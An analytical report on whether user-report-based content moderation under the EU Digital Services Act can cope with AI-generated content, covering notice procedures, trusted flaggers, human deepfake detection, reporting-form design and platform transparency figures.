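# User reports, trusted flaggers and AI-generated content: can moderation that relies on reports keep pace?

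## How flagging works and what the Digital Services Act adds

Content moderation is how an online platform deals with posts, videos, adverts and accounts that break the law or the platform's own rules. The platform can remove an item, rank it lower, cut off its advertising income or suspend the account behind it. It learns of these items from its own staff and software, or from reports (also called flags), in which somebody outside the platform says that an item breaks the law or the rules.

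Generative AI makes it easy to produce synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI generated or substantially altered, and this content reaches platforms in bulk. The same tools make it easy to write reports about it. Whether moderation that relies on reports can keep pace depends on what happens after a report is submitted. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (the Act) regulates much of that process.

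Platforms take far more moderation measures on their own initiative than in response to reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the figures that eight large social media platforms had to publish for the second half of 2025. Facebook counted 171.8 million measures taken on its own initiative under its own rules, and 155,213 taken after notices, the Act's word for reports of allegedly illegal content. The ratio is about 1,100 to one. The corresponding figures were 20.9 million and 388,095 for X, and 30 million and 418,761 for YouTube, excluding adverts.

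These counts probably understate what users contribute. The EU's reporting template defines an own-initiative measure as any measure that followed neither an order from a public authority nor a notice of illegal content. A user's complaint that a post breaks a platform's own rules is neither. In *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6*, a blog analysis of the same filings, Maynard concluded that most very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) count removals that follow such complaints as their own initiative. X, however, attributed every decision it filed in the EU's public database to some kind of notification, and Snapchat attributed 72% of its decisions to notices of illegal content. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of removals began with a user.

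### The flag as a voluntary tool

For most of the flag button's history, platforms offered it because it suited them. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, found two uses for it. It spread the work of policing an enormous collection among users, and it let the company defend a contested removal by claiming to follow its community's wishes. At that time, YouTube and Twitter reviewed material only after somebody had flagged it, while Facebook also looked for violations itself.

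Flagging tools let users explain very little. On Vine, a short-video service, users could press "report a post" and do nothing more. YouTube allowed the most detail, with menus and sub-menus of reasons and, from 2013, a field for the time code of the offending scene and 500 characters of explanation. Most sites didn't show users what happened to their complaints, though Facebook had a dashboard that tracked each one. A flag was also evidence only that someone objected. When a Facebook user posted a still of two men kissing from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, other users flagged it as graphic sexual content and Facebook took it down. After a public row, the company put it back and apologised.

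Platforms soon gave some flaggers more weight than others. YouTube launched its Trusted Flagger programme in 2012, according to Tubefilter's *Shifting Focus Within YouTube’s ‘Trusted Flagger’ Program Has Angered Some Participants* (2021). Volunteers, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could flag many videos at once, see the resulting decisions, and get faster reviews. Crawford and Gillespie reported that London's Metropolitan Police used this status to flag videos it considered extremist.

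YouTube relied less on volunteer flaggers as its software improved. Tubefilter (2022) reported that automated detection was first to catch 92% of the videos YouTube removed in the last quarter of 2021, and the company shifted the programme towards specialised organisations. It dropped individual flaggers in May 2022 and renamed the programme "Priority Flagger" in June 2023, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

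Amazon and Meta ran similar schemes. *Article 22 Digital Services Act* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) describes such arrangements as bilateral and voluntary, which in practice meant that the platform picked its partners and could change the terms. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in 2023 and has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Companies may keep their voluntary schemes, but hosting services of every size now have legal duties when they handle ordinary reports of illegal content.

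### One notice, from sending to appeal

Someone on Instagram might see an advert in which a well-known politician praises an investment scheme, and suspect that AI made the video. They can send a notice under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram have appeared on European screens billions of times, and scammers regularly use AI-generated impersonations of public figures.

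Anybody may do so, with or without an account. In the Act's final text, as the Council of the EU published it, the reporting channel has to be electronic and easy to use. The preamble adds that it should sit close to the item and be at least as easy to find as the button for breaches of house rules. The platform must enable senders to include four things:

- a substantiated explanation of why they consider the item illegal;
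- its exact location, normally a web address;
- their name and email address, except in notices about child sexual abuse;
- a statement that they believe in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

Asking senders who they are is meant to deter misuse. According to another part of the preamble, the form should allow identification but not require it, so an anonymous notice presumably still counts.

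All this requires more effort than Vine's single click did, and the design of the form matters a good deal. In preliminary findings of October 2025, the Commission raised concerns about the reporting and complaint tools on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered to change them, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made the offer legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry it out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users must be able to report illegal content in two clicks, according to Euronews' *Meta muss illegale Inhalte auf Facebook und Instagram in zwei Klicks* (2026).

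Once the notice about the fake politician arrives, the platform must confirm receipt without undue delay if the sender left an electronic address. More importantly, the notice can affect the platform's liability. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for what its users store if it has no actual knowledge of illegal content, or if it acts expeditiously once it does. In a claim for damages, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent also counts as knowledge. The Act does not impose a general duty to look for illegal content, but a notice can give the platform knowledge of it if a diligent provider could identify the illegality from the notice without a detailed legal examination.

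A notice with links to the advert and to the politician's public denial would probably meet that condition. A notice claiming that a blog post defames a local businessman probably would not, because the answer depends on disputed facts. A notice also gives the platform knowledge of only the specific item it identifies, which is a serious limit when the same video is circulating in hundreds of copies. When a notice is clear, the platform risks liability if it waits and very little if it removes the item. Legal scholars have long suspected that such rules push companies towards removing too much, although van de Kerkhof points out that platforms disclose too little to show whether this happens.

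The notice then joins a queue. Article 16 sets no deadline in hours or days, but it requires the platform to decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". The preamble gives an alleged threat to someone's life as an example of when to act without delay. Otherwise, the platform largely decides the order in which it handles notices. Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers within their field. These are organisations that a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, has approved for their expertise in some kind of illegal content. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* makes clear that platforms still make the decision on these notices.

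A person, a program or both decide what happens to flagged content. Reviewers can apply the law or the platform's terms, and they often apply the terms. YouTube's reviewers check a flagged video against all of the company's guidelines, whatever reason the flagger selected, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. LinkedIn and Pinterest told the EU that when content breaks both the law and their rules, they record it as a breach of the rules. Public counts of "illegal" content are therefore too low, and someone who sent a legal notice may see the content removed without learning whether the platform thought it unlawful.

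The platform must then explain its decision to two people. It must tell the sender of the notice what it decided and how to contest the decision, and disclose any use of automated means to process the notice or decide. KPMG, the accounting firm, compared the independent audits of large platforms for 2024/2025 and found that this duty drew more negative opinions than any other, in 43% of the reports. The person who posted the item gets a statement of reasons, which sets out the restriction, the facts, the legal or contractual ground, whether a notice prompted the decision and whether automation played a part. Platforms also file these statements in a public EU database. The Act exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" from the duty to explain, so a platform that removes a bot network's adverts need not send an explanation to each account.

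Either side then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and can go on to an outside dispute body or a court.

### Three kinds of synthetic content

The Act defines illegal content as information that does not comply with EU law, or with a member state's law that itself complies with EU law. The same definition applies to a photograph and an AI-generated picture, and being synthetic does not in itself make content illegal. For anyone reporting synthetic content, much depends on which of three groups it belongs to.

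Illegal synthetic content includes sexual abuse imagery of children, fraud such as the fake politician's advert, and, where the law forbids it, non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a person, real or generated, shared without that person's consent). People can report this content through the full Article 16 procedure, and trusted flaggers can report it too. The law firm Cooley also describes a new ban in the EU's AI Act on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people or child sexual abuse material. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026. The ban does not remove images already in circulation, so victims still need the notice procedure.

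Other synthetic content breaks only a platform's rules. The usual example is an unlabelled deepfake (a realistic fake of a real person or event), which a platform may require to be labelled even when the scene it shows harms nobody and breaks no law. Reports of such content go through the platform's channel for rule violations, and because the content is lawful, they don't give the platform knowledge that could make it liable. Trusted flaggers get no priority in this channel. Google tells them that it prioritises their notices of illegal content but not their reports of product policy violations.

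Since 2 August 2026, however, the AI Act has required those who operate systems that generate deepfakes to disclose that the material is artificial. AKOS notes that a later postponement for makers of AI systems does not cover this duty. On a plain reading of the Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content, a missing label can therefore make a harmless deepfake illegal. The AI Act exempts people who use such systems purely privately, so whether an unlabelled deepfake is illegal may depend on whether a company or a hobbyist made it, which a viewer can rarely tell.

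Some mass-produced material, such as machine-written articles, filler videos and repeated variations on one cute animal, is lawful and breaks no platform rule. Users may dislike it and report it, but reviewers have no grounds to remove it. The platform can rank it lower, but it falls outside a trusted flagger's role. It becomes spam only when the volume is deceptive, as with fake accounts pushing adverts. Until then, reviewers still have to spend time on each report.

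### Precision, recall and base rate

Judging whether reports work requires three measures. Suppose 5 of 100 posts break the rules, and users report 8 posts, 4 of which break the rules. The base rate is the share of all posts that break the rules, whether or not anyone reports them, here 5%. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 4 out of 8, or 50%, so reviewers spend time on four harmless posts. Recall is the share of all violating posts that users report, here 4 out of 5, or 80%, so one violating post goes unreported.

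If 95 lawful synthetic posts are then added, and users wrongly report them at the same rate as the earlier harmless ones (4 in 95), the reviewer receives 12 reports, of which 4 are correct. Recall is still 80%, but precision drops to 33% because the base rate has fallen to 2.6%. Users are no more careless than before, but the reviewer has to check 50% more reports without finding any more violations.

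Platforms often quote a fourth figure, accuracy, which is the share of all items that a system judges correctly. When violations are rare, accuracy makes a system look better than it is. In the first example, a platform that removed nothing would be 95% accurate but would miss every violation. The platforms' filings for the second half of 2025, collected by Trujillo and colleagues, show the same effect. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation. If Meta rounded to two decimals, as it seems to have, these figures are consistent only if violations make up about 1% or less of the items.

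All of these are the companies' own figures, and the recall figures deserve the least trust because they require an estimate of everything the system missed. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for adverts, which can hardly have been calculated by the same method. Facebook's recall figure is easier to believe, if only because it is unflattering. Meta estimates that its software misses nearly half of the violating material on Facebook, and the company will learn of that material only if its staff find it or someone reports it.

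## What users notice and report

An item that a platform's software has missed gets reported only if someone sees it, recognises that something is wrong and takes the trouble to send a report.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fraudulent video reaches 1,000 people, 60% of them recognize the fraud, and 1% of those report it. The platform receives six reports, which is plenty. If the fraudsters instead use AI to make 50 versions that each reach 20 people, the platform still receives about six reports, but these cover at most six versions and leave at least 44 unreported. Reporting works best on items that many people see, and generative AI makes it easy to spread the same audience over more items.

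### Telling synthetic from real

Researchers usually test recognition by showing people a mix of real and synthetic items and asking which is which. If half are synthetic, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies in which 13,197 people judged still pictures of faces. Accuracy was 56.1%, and people did better on real faces than on fake ones.

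*As good as chance* pools a broader set of 56 papers, with 86,155 participants and research up to October 2024. Average detection accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The margin of error for each average includes 50%, so these data don't establish that people do better than guessing. Training, feedback and help from software raised accuracy to about 65%. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection, but a platform can't give all its users such training.

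For *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 973 American adults in November 2025 and showed each 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Nine were real, and nine came from the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, with individual scores ranging from 22% to 100%.

How well people spot a fake video depends heavily on how it was made. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 clips, half of them real, and were right 60% of the time. They recognised as fake 79% of the clips that a model had animated from an image, but only 49% of those in which a model had extended the edges of the picture and 43% of those generated from a written description.

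Fake footage of wars and disasters gives similar results. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, gave the opening frames of 1,830 real clips of such events to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fakes. Reviewers judged 71.9% of the real clips and 60.3% of the fakes correctly. They identified 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators, 52.9% of those from closed-source generators, and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, a closed-source model.

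Software had trouble with the same material. Five reviewers all mistook 633 of the fakes for real, and on a test built from those videos Google's Gemini scored 54.7%, where guessing scores 50%. When Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a clip as people pass it around social media, the percentage of fakes that specially trained models caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. A platform therefore can't assume its detectors will catch the fakes its users miss.

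Some experiments have more encouraging results. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), which used deepfakes with sound, hearing participants were 88.0% accurate. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were 76.4% accurate, mainly because they rejected more of the genuine clips. In *Is this real?* (January 2026), people separated deepfakes from real videos fairly well and did better than an established detection program. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people classify both faces and voices better than chance, though skill at one does not carry over to the other. Sound probably explains part of the difference from Xue and colleagues' results, since their clips were silent and a voice gives people another way to notice flaws.

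Several people together can also judge content better than one. In *Warning*, a 2023 experiment on fake speech, individual listeners misjudged a quarter of the clips, but the average of their answers separated real from fake speech about as well as the best software. A platform that receives several independent reports of one item could benefit in the same way. Averaging doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake, as the five reviewers did with those 633 crisis videos.

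It's hard to say whether people spot fakes better or worse in an ordinary feed than in these experiments. People scrolling a feed haven't been asked to look for fakes, so the possibility may not occur to them. But a feed also shows who posted a clip, what the caption claims and how other people have replied, and any of these can reveal a fake that looks perfect.

People are also unreliable judges of their own skill. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that most people overrate themselves, because they remember their correct guesses and rarely learn when a fake has fooled them. Xue and colleagues found that participants predicted their own scores almost exactly, at 62% on average, but overestimated how they ranked against other people by about 13 percentile points.

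Participants who were overconfident about individual clips tended to classify clips as human-made and were more willing to share them with family or friends. This is a correlation, and average willingness to share was low, but some people deceived by a fake may pass it on. Frequent users of AI tools and people who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident on every measure, so familiarity with AI does not guarantee good reports.

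### When recognition matters

How much these figures matter depends on the harm. A woman whose face somebody has put on a naked body knows the picture is fake, however realistic it is, and a politician knows they never recorded an advert for an investment scheme. Their difficulty is finding the fake, which may circulate in a group they don't belong to. They may hear of it only if an acquaintance tells them.

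Other content is illegal whatever its origin. If a language model wrote a death threat, the reader still needs to recognise only the threat.

Fraud and fake news footage, by contrast, work only on people who believe them. People who recognise a scam advert lose nothing by scrolling past it, and those who are fooled have no reason to report it until they have lost money, by which time the advert may be gone. *Between Click and Consequence* (2025), a study of reporting channels by the German non-profit Das NETTZ, found that 93% of the social media users surveyed considered fraud problematic or rather problematic, the highest share for any type of content it asked about. If users report few scams, this is more likely because they don't recognise them in time than because they don't care. In that case, the most dependable reporters are the people and companies that scammers impersonate.

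Fake footage of a flood often shows no real person who could recognize it as fake and report it. Local residents, journalists and fact-checkers may know there was no flood, but they have to come across the footage first.

The AI Act's duty to label deepfakes is hard to enforce through user reports, because viewers must know that a clip is synthetic to report a missing label, and people are poor at judging this. Viewers can most easily spot breaches involving crude fakes, which are the least likely to mislead anyone.

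### Who takes the trouble

Das NETTZ and researchers from Mainz and Munich surveyed 2,040 German-speaking social media users aged 18 to 69 in July 2025. Among respondents, 45% had reported problematic content at least once. Younger people, people with more education, people on the political left and people who worried about the effects of such content on society were more likely to have done so. Men and women did not differ in this respect. The people who report therefore differ from users as a whole, which affects what they flag.

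People who have been targets of online hate are much more likely to have reported it. Das NETTZ cites a 2024 German survey in which 34% of all respondents had reported online hate to a platform, compared with 74% of those personally affected by it. In another 2024 study, 54% of 890 people who had received insults online had reported them to a platform or a public authority. The surveys used different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. All of them count people who have ever reported something, so someone who did it once five years ago counts as much as someone who does it weekly. They don't measure what proportion of the harmful items people see gets reported, which could be very small even if nearly half of users have reported something at some time.

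When Das NETTZ asked people why they had not reported content, 36% said reporting was pointless and 32% said the content did not interest them enough. Some 28% said they had never come across anything problematic, 26% had not found a suitable channel, and 19% lacked the time.

Some evidence supports people who think reporting is pointless. Das NETTZ describes a test in which Maldita, a Spanish non-governmental organisation, sent Facebook legal notices about 58 fraudulent posts, 93% of which were still online a week later. When Maldita reported posts as breaches of Facebook's own rules, 17% were removed. In a similar test, platforms removed 44% of 151 items that the German non-profit HateAid had reported as illegal. Both samples are small, and campaigning organisations chose them, so they can't give a general removal rate. They do suggest that users often report something and see nothing happen.

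### The legal form and the quick form

The duties in Article 16 apply only when a user reports content as illegal, not when they report it as a breach of the platform's rules. HateAid argues that platforms steer people towards the channel for rule breaches, where the company has fewer legal duties.

Das NETTZ showed participants comments that courts had found criminal, including threats and racist abuse, and randomly assigned each person to a mock-up of the reporting process on Meta's platforms, TikTok or X. Only 9% of participants used the legal channel on the Meta version, 2% on TikTok's and 11% on X's. In separate interviews with 20 people, Das NETTZ found that many picked the first category that seemed to fit, such as hate speech, and never reached the option for illegal content.

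Participants who did choose the legal channel abandoned 27% of their reports, compared with 4% of reports under the platform's rules. Of everyone who gave up, 32% no longer knew how to continue, and about a quarter found the options overwhelming. The legal wording also frightened people. One interviewee, asked to sign a declaration, said "I'd immediately be afraid of doing something wrong."

The 27% figure is based on a small group. Judging by Das NETTZ's totals, about 150 of the 2,040 participants chose the legal channel and about 110 finished. They chose the channel themselves, so they may differ from the other participants. Only about one in twenty of all participants completed a legal notice, although a court had already judged the comment criminal. The share may be even lower in real life, because the mock-up left out the step in which users give their name.

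The Commission's preliminary findings of October 2025 against Meta's reporting tools came out of proceedings it opened in April 2024. In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) made a similar complaint about Meta's form for reporting children under 13, which took up to seven clicks to reach and did not fill in any information for users.

The commitments that the European Commission then accepted from Meta go beyond the two-click limit. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), reaching the form used to take between 11 and 20 clicks. Meta will also

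- fill in the web address and the user's name for people who are signed in;
- let users pick a common category, such as fraud or illegal goods, in place of a legal explanation;
- separate reports of illegal content from reports about its own rules;
- remove emotionally manipulative wording, including prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting.

Most of Meta's commitments address obstacles that Das NETTZ found, so fewer people should abandon a legal notice once they have started one. It is less certain that many more people will start one. The mock-up of X first asked participants whether they were reporting illegal content or a breach of the rules, which is close to what Meta has promised, and 89% still chose the rules. A better form also does little for the 36% who think reporting is pointless. The commitments cover only Facebook and Instagram.

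A simpler form may also produce less useful notices. A notice affects the platform's liability only if it makes the illegality plain, and a user who selects "fraud" from a menu tells the reviewer less than one who explains why the advert is fraudulent. The missing explanation may matter a good deal when the advert is a convincing deepfake, though it hardly matters for an obvious scam.

### What the platforms' counts show

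Platforms file statements of reasons in the EU's public database and also publish totals in a periodic transparency report. The numbers in the two sources should roughly agree. Trujillo and colleagues compared them for their eight platforms in the second half of 2025, using all 630 million statements the platforms filed. The table shows the counts, with totals added.

| Platform | Own-initiative actions under platform rules (platform's report) | Actions after Article 16 notices (platform's report) | Actions after Article 16 notices (EU database) | Actions after trusted flaggers' notices (platform's report) |
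|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 155,213 | 186,213 | 1,116 |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 89,275 | 81,599 | 476 |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 484 | 24,570 | no figure |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 1,362 | 335 | 362 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 2,961 | 1,755,538 | 407 |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 95,993 | 59,412 | 120 |
| X | 20.9 million | 388,095 | no figure | 922 |
| YouTube, including adverts | 78.2 million | 418,761 | 210,933 | 84 |
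| Total | 793.6 million | 1,152,144 | 2,318,600 | 3,487 |

Platforms reported taking about 690 actions on their own initiative for every action that followed an Article 16 notice. For every action that followed a trusted flagger's notice, about 330 followed notices from others.

The database figures differ, mostly because of Snapchat. The database lists 1.76 million notice-based actions by Snapchat, three quarters of the database total, while Snapchat's own report lists 2,961. According to the report, Snapchat acted on its own initiative about 6,700 times for each time it acted on a notice. According to the database, it acted on notices two and a half times as often as on its own initiative (0.69 million actions). One possible explanation is that Snapchat filed ordinary user reports as legal notices in the database and left them out of its report, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

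Other platforms show the opposite mismatch, with more actions in their own reports than in the database. YouTube reported twice as many actions after Article 16 notices as it filed in the database, and 84 actions after trusted flaggers' notices where the database has one. It also reported 30 million own-initiative actions on users' content, against 0.17 million in the database. Trujillo and colleagues stress that you can't tell from a mismatch which source is correct. The cause may be an error, a different way of counting or a different reading of the law.

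Differences between platforms are another reason to treat the reported counts with caution. X took about six actions after Article 16 notices for every 1,000 monthly EU users, Facebook about 0.6 and Snapchat 0.03. X's users may well come across more illegal content, and its reporting form displays the legal option prominently, but neither is likely to explain the 200-fold gap between X and Snapchat. Much of it must come from what each company chooses to count as a notice.

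The 793.6 million also includes removals that followed ordinary complaints under platform rules, which most platforms count as their own initiative. The ratio of 690 to one therefore compares formal legal notices with everything else, and is a poor measure of how much platforms depend on their users.

The two sides of the ratio also cover different kinds of moderation. More than three quarters of Meta's statements in the database concern whole accounts, and adverts account for 48 million of YouTube's own-initiative actions. Removing a fake account before anyone has seen its posts adds one to the count, as does removing a death threat that a user reported. The counts cover actions, so they omit notices that the platform rejected, and one notice can lead to several actions. The ratio supports only a narrower conclusion, that the legal channel created by the Act produces a very small part of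 the moderation on these platforms. This fits Das NETTZ's finding that few people use it.

The data can't show how many of the notices concerned synthetic content. The database has a label for synthetic media, but X attached it to nearly all of its roughly 218,000 statements and TikTok never used it. X also reported making almost every decision fully manually and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

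The platforms' estimates of their software's recall give some idea of how much is left for users to find. Most are high, with LinkedIn reporting 0.87, Pinterest, TikTok and Snapchat between 0.93 and 0.95, and X 0.99. Instagram reported 0.73 and Facebook 0.52. If software took most of Facebook's 171.8 million own-initiative actions and 96% of them were correct, as the company's precision figure implies, a recall of 0.52 means that the software missed about 150 million violating items in six months. This is a crude estimate, since staff took some of those actions and a large share of the violations are probably spam and fake accounts. Facebook acted on Article 16 notices 155,213 times in the same period, or about once for every thousand items its software missed by this estimate. Complaints under Facebook's own rules will have caught some of the rest, but Meta doesn't publish how many.

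## How accurate user reports are

A platform can measure the precision of its users' reports by having trained reviewers judge a random sample of them without seeing the first decision. Measuring recall takes far more work, because reviewers must also judge a random sample of posts that nobody reported. If one post in 10,000 breaks the rules, they will check about 10,000 posts for every violation they find. Platforms rarely publish such measurements, so outsiders rely mostly on experiments and on counts of reports and the actions that followed.

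### One flag and two flags

Suppose a platform carries one million items, 1% of which break the rules, and one user looks at each item. If users flag half of the violating items and 2% of the rest, they produce 5,000 correct flags on the 10,000 violating items and 19,800 wrong ones on the 990,000 harmless items. The precision of these flags is only about 20%, because there are 99 harmless items for every violating one.

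Now suppose two users look at each item and the platform acts only when both flag it. If they decide independently, both will flag a violating item 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and a harmless one 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). The platform then acts correctly on 2,500 items and wrongly on 396, a precision of 86%, but recall falls from 50% to 25%.

The improvement comes from users being 25 times as likely to flag a violating item as a harmless one. Each independent flag therefore multiplies the odds of a violation by 25. Those odds are 1 to 99 before any flags, 25 to 99 after one flag and 625 to 99 after two.

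Users who share a bias do not decide independently. If one in ten of the 19,800 harmless items offends both users for the same reason, the second flag on those items is certain. The number of harmless items flagged by both users then rises from 396 to about 2,340, and precision drops from 86% to 52%. If the second user is a friend who flags whatever the first user flags, the second flag adds no information and precision returns to 20%.

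According to *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), some people flag content that breaks no rule because they object to its politics, are coordinating with others against it, or have a grudge against the person who posted it. The number of reports alone doesn't reveal the motive. Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report* (2026) states that 72.9% of the accounts reported by its users that year received more than one report. Some belonged to repeat offenders, some had posted controversial but permitted opinions, and some were targets of organised campaigns. Bluesky therefore doesn't review a post sooner when more people report it. Platforms can also give more weight to reports from people whose past reports proved right.

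### Bias towards one's own side

Enock, Margetts and Bright (2026) ran five preregistered experiments with 1,581 American adults in 2023 to measure how far people's political loyalties affect what they flag. *Royal Society Open Science* accepted their paper, *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, in June 2026.

Each participant read a short news article and then 48 invented comments beneath it. Half were abusive comments that the researchers had adapted from real online abuse, including threats and descriptions of people as vermin. The other half were mild criticism, for example that a party's supporters were boring. Participants clicked a flag icon under any comment that they found offensive and would normally report.

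The five experiments covered party politics, vaccination, climate change and, twice, abortion. Participants in each were split about evenly between the two sides of the issue. In the first four experiments, each participant saw comments about only their own side or only the opposing side. In the last, each participant saw comments about both. The researchers used the same insults for both sides, so differences in flagging should come mainly from who the target was.

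| Topic | Abuse of own side flagged | Abuse of other side flagged | Criticism of own side flagged | Criticism of other side flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party politics | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion, one side as target | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Abortion, both sides as targets | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

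Overall, participants flagged between 47% and 60% of the abuse and between 1.3% and 3.5% of the criticism. Enock and colleagues report that participants were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side than abuse of the other side. These figures come from odds ratios, which compare the odds of flagging (the chance of flagging divided by the chance of not flagging). When people flag about half of the items, odds ratios exaggerate the difference in how often they flag. In party politics, participants flagged 50.5% of the abuse of their own side and 43.8% of the abuse of the other side, an increase of about 15%, but the odds were 31% higher. Across the five experiments, the increase in the share of abuse flagged ranges from 7% to 22%.

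The bias on harmless comments was stronger. In the first four experiments, people flagged mild criticism of their own side four to nine times as often as mild criticism of the other side. Requiring two flags makes the bias worse. On the climate change figures, two people from the criticised side would both flag a mild comment about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 0.0025% for two people from the other side. A ninefold bias becomes roughly an 85-fold one, so a lawful post that reaches mainly the people it criticises is far more likely to collect two wrong flags.

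In the party politics experiment, only Republicans showed the bias. They flagged 54.9% of the abuse of their own side and 41.8% of the abuse of Democrats, while Democrats flagged about 46% of both. Elsewhere both sides showed some bias, and Enock and colleagues found no consistent difference between left and right. The gap for abuse was smallest when participants saw attacks on both sides. The researchers suggest that professional moderators, who see abuse of every group, may therefore judge more evenly than ordinary users, but did not test this.

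The mock feed can't show how precise real reports are, because half of its comments were abusive. Between 94% and 97% of participants' flags on the 48 comments were on abusive ones. If only 1% of comments were abusive and people flagged abusive and harmless comments at the same rates as in the experiments, precision would be between 14% and 27%, close to the 20% in the worked example. Real precision is probably higher, since the harmless comments in the experiments all criticised somebody, and few people would flag harmless posts that don't, such as holiday photos.

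The mock feed also probably overstates how much abuse people report. Enock and colleagues paid their participants, warned them that some comments might be hateful, reminded them how to flag and gave them no form to fill in. They cite a 2023 finding by the British regulator Ofcom that only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful item they came across. The comments in the mock feed had no usernames, pictures or like counts. Flags had no consequences for anyone, so nobody had a reason to flag out of revenge.

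### How often platforms act on reports

A few platforms publish figures on both the reports they receive and the actions that follow. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers reports that Snapchat users worldwide made under the messaging app's own rules in the second half of 2025. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers legal notices from the EU in the first half of 2025. Tumblr's *Government Information Requests* includes copyright and trademark complaints to the blogging service, and Jodel, a social app for local communities, gives figures for Saudi Arabia.

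| Platform and kind of report | Reports | Actions | Actions per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat, own rules, July–December 2025 | 22,125,467 | 6,858,386 | 31 |
| Jodel, discrimination and violence, July–December 2025 | 675,077 | 475,876 | 70 |
| Google Maps, legal notices, January–June 2025 | 935,387 | 934,193 | 100 |
| YouTube, legal notices, January–June 2025 | 741,820 | 424,148 | 57 |
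| Google Play, legal notices, January–June 2025 | 2,263 | 857 | 38 |
| Tumblr, trademark complaints, all of 2025 | 364 | 11 | 3 |

These rates range from 3% to 100%, and much of the difference depends on the kind of complaint. For trademark complaints, Tumblr requires proof of a registered trademark and then considers whether the blog actually confuses anyone, which most complaints evidently fail to establish. Tumblr judged a higher share of copyright complaints valid, 46% in the second half of 2025.

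Tumblr's rates also depend on which reports the company leaves out. For the first half of 2025, Tumblr gives a valid share of 37% for copyright notices, but this excludes 995 mass-produced notices about gambling spam, none of which led to a removal for copyright infringement. Counting them as invalid would lower the share to about 24%. Tumblr's parent company, Automattic, has also received automated complaints on WordPress.com. Its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes one firm that used AI to generate notices about content the service did not host, and sent 838 unusable reports in six months.

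Snapchat's rate is more informative because the company also estimates its base rate. About one in every 10,000 views of Snaps and Stories, the app's short posts, shows content that breaks the rules. If 31% of reports are correct, users must be roughly 4,500 times as likely to report a view of violating content as a view of harmless content, compared with 25 times in the worked example. The comparison is crude, because people also report whole accounts and private messages, but it suggests that Snapchat's users almost never report harmless content by accident, though they may also ignore most violations.

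False information is an exception. Snapchat users chose this category for 795,267 reports, and the company took 5,202 actions for false information, fewer than one per 100 reports. Snap files each action under the rule it applied, whatever category the reporter chose, so a fake investment video may be counted as fraud or spam. Even so, Snap rarely found content false. Some users probably pick the category for claims they dislike. Moderators may also be unable to check a claim in the time available, since the typical action came about a minute after the report.

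A platform can receive too few legal notices to calculate a meaningful accuracy rate. Tumblr received 120 notices of illegal content from the EU in the second half of 2025, including 38 about hate speech and 26 about terrorism, and staff reviewed them all by hand. Google Maps received almost 8,000 times as many in six months, and software processed two thirds of them with no human involvement.

### When a correct report leads to nothing

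The number of actions per 100 reports can understate or overstate precision, the share of reports that are correct. If 100 people report the same scam advert and the platform removes it once, all 100 reports are correct but the action rate is 1%. The rate can overstate precision when one legal notice lists several web addresses, because a single notice can then lead to several actions. A correct report may also lead to no removal, either because the post is gone before a reviewer opens the report or because the platform labels it instead.

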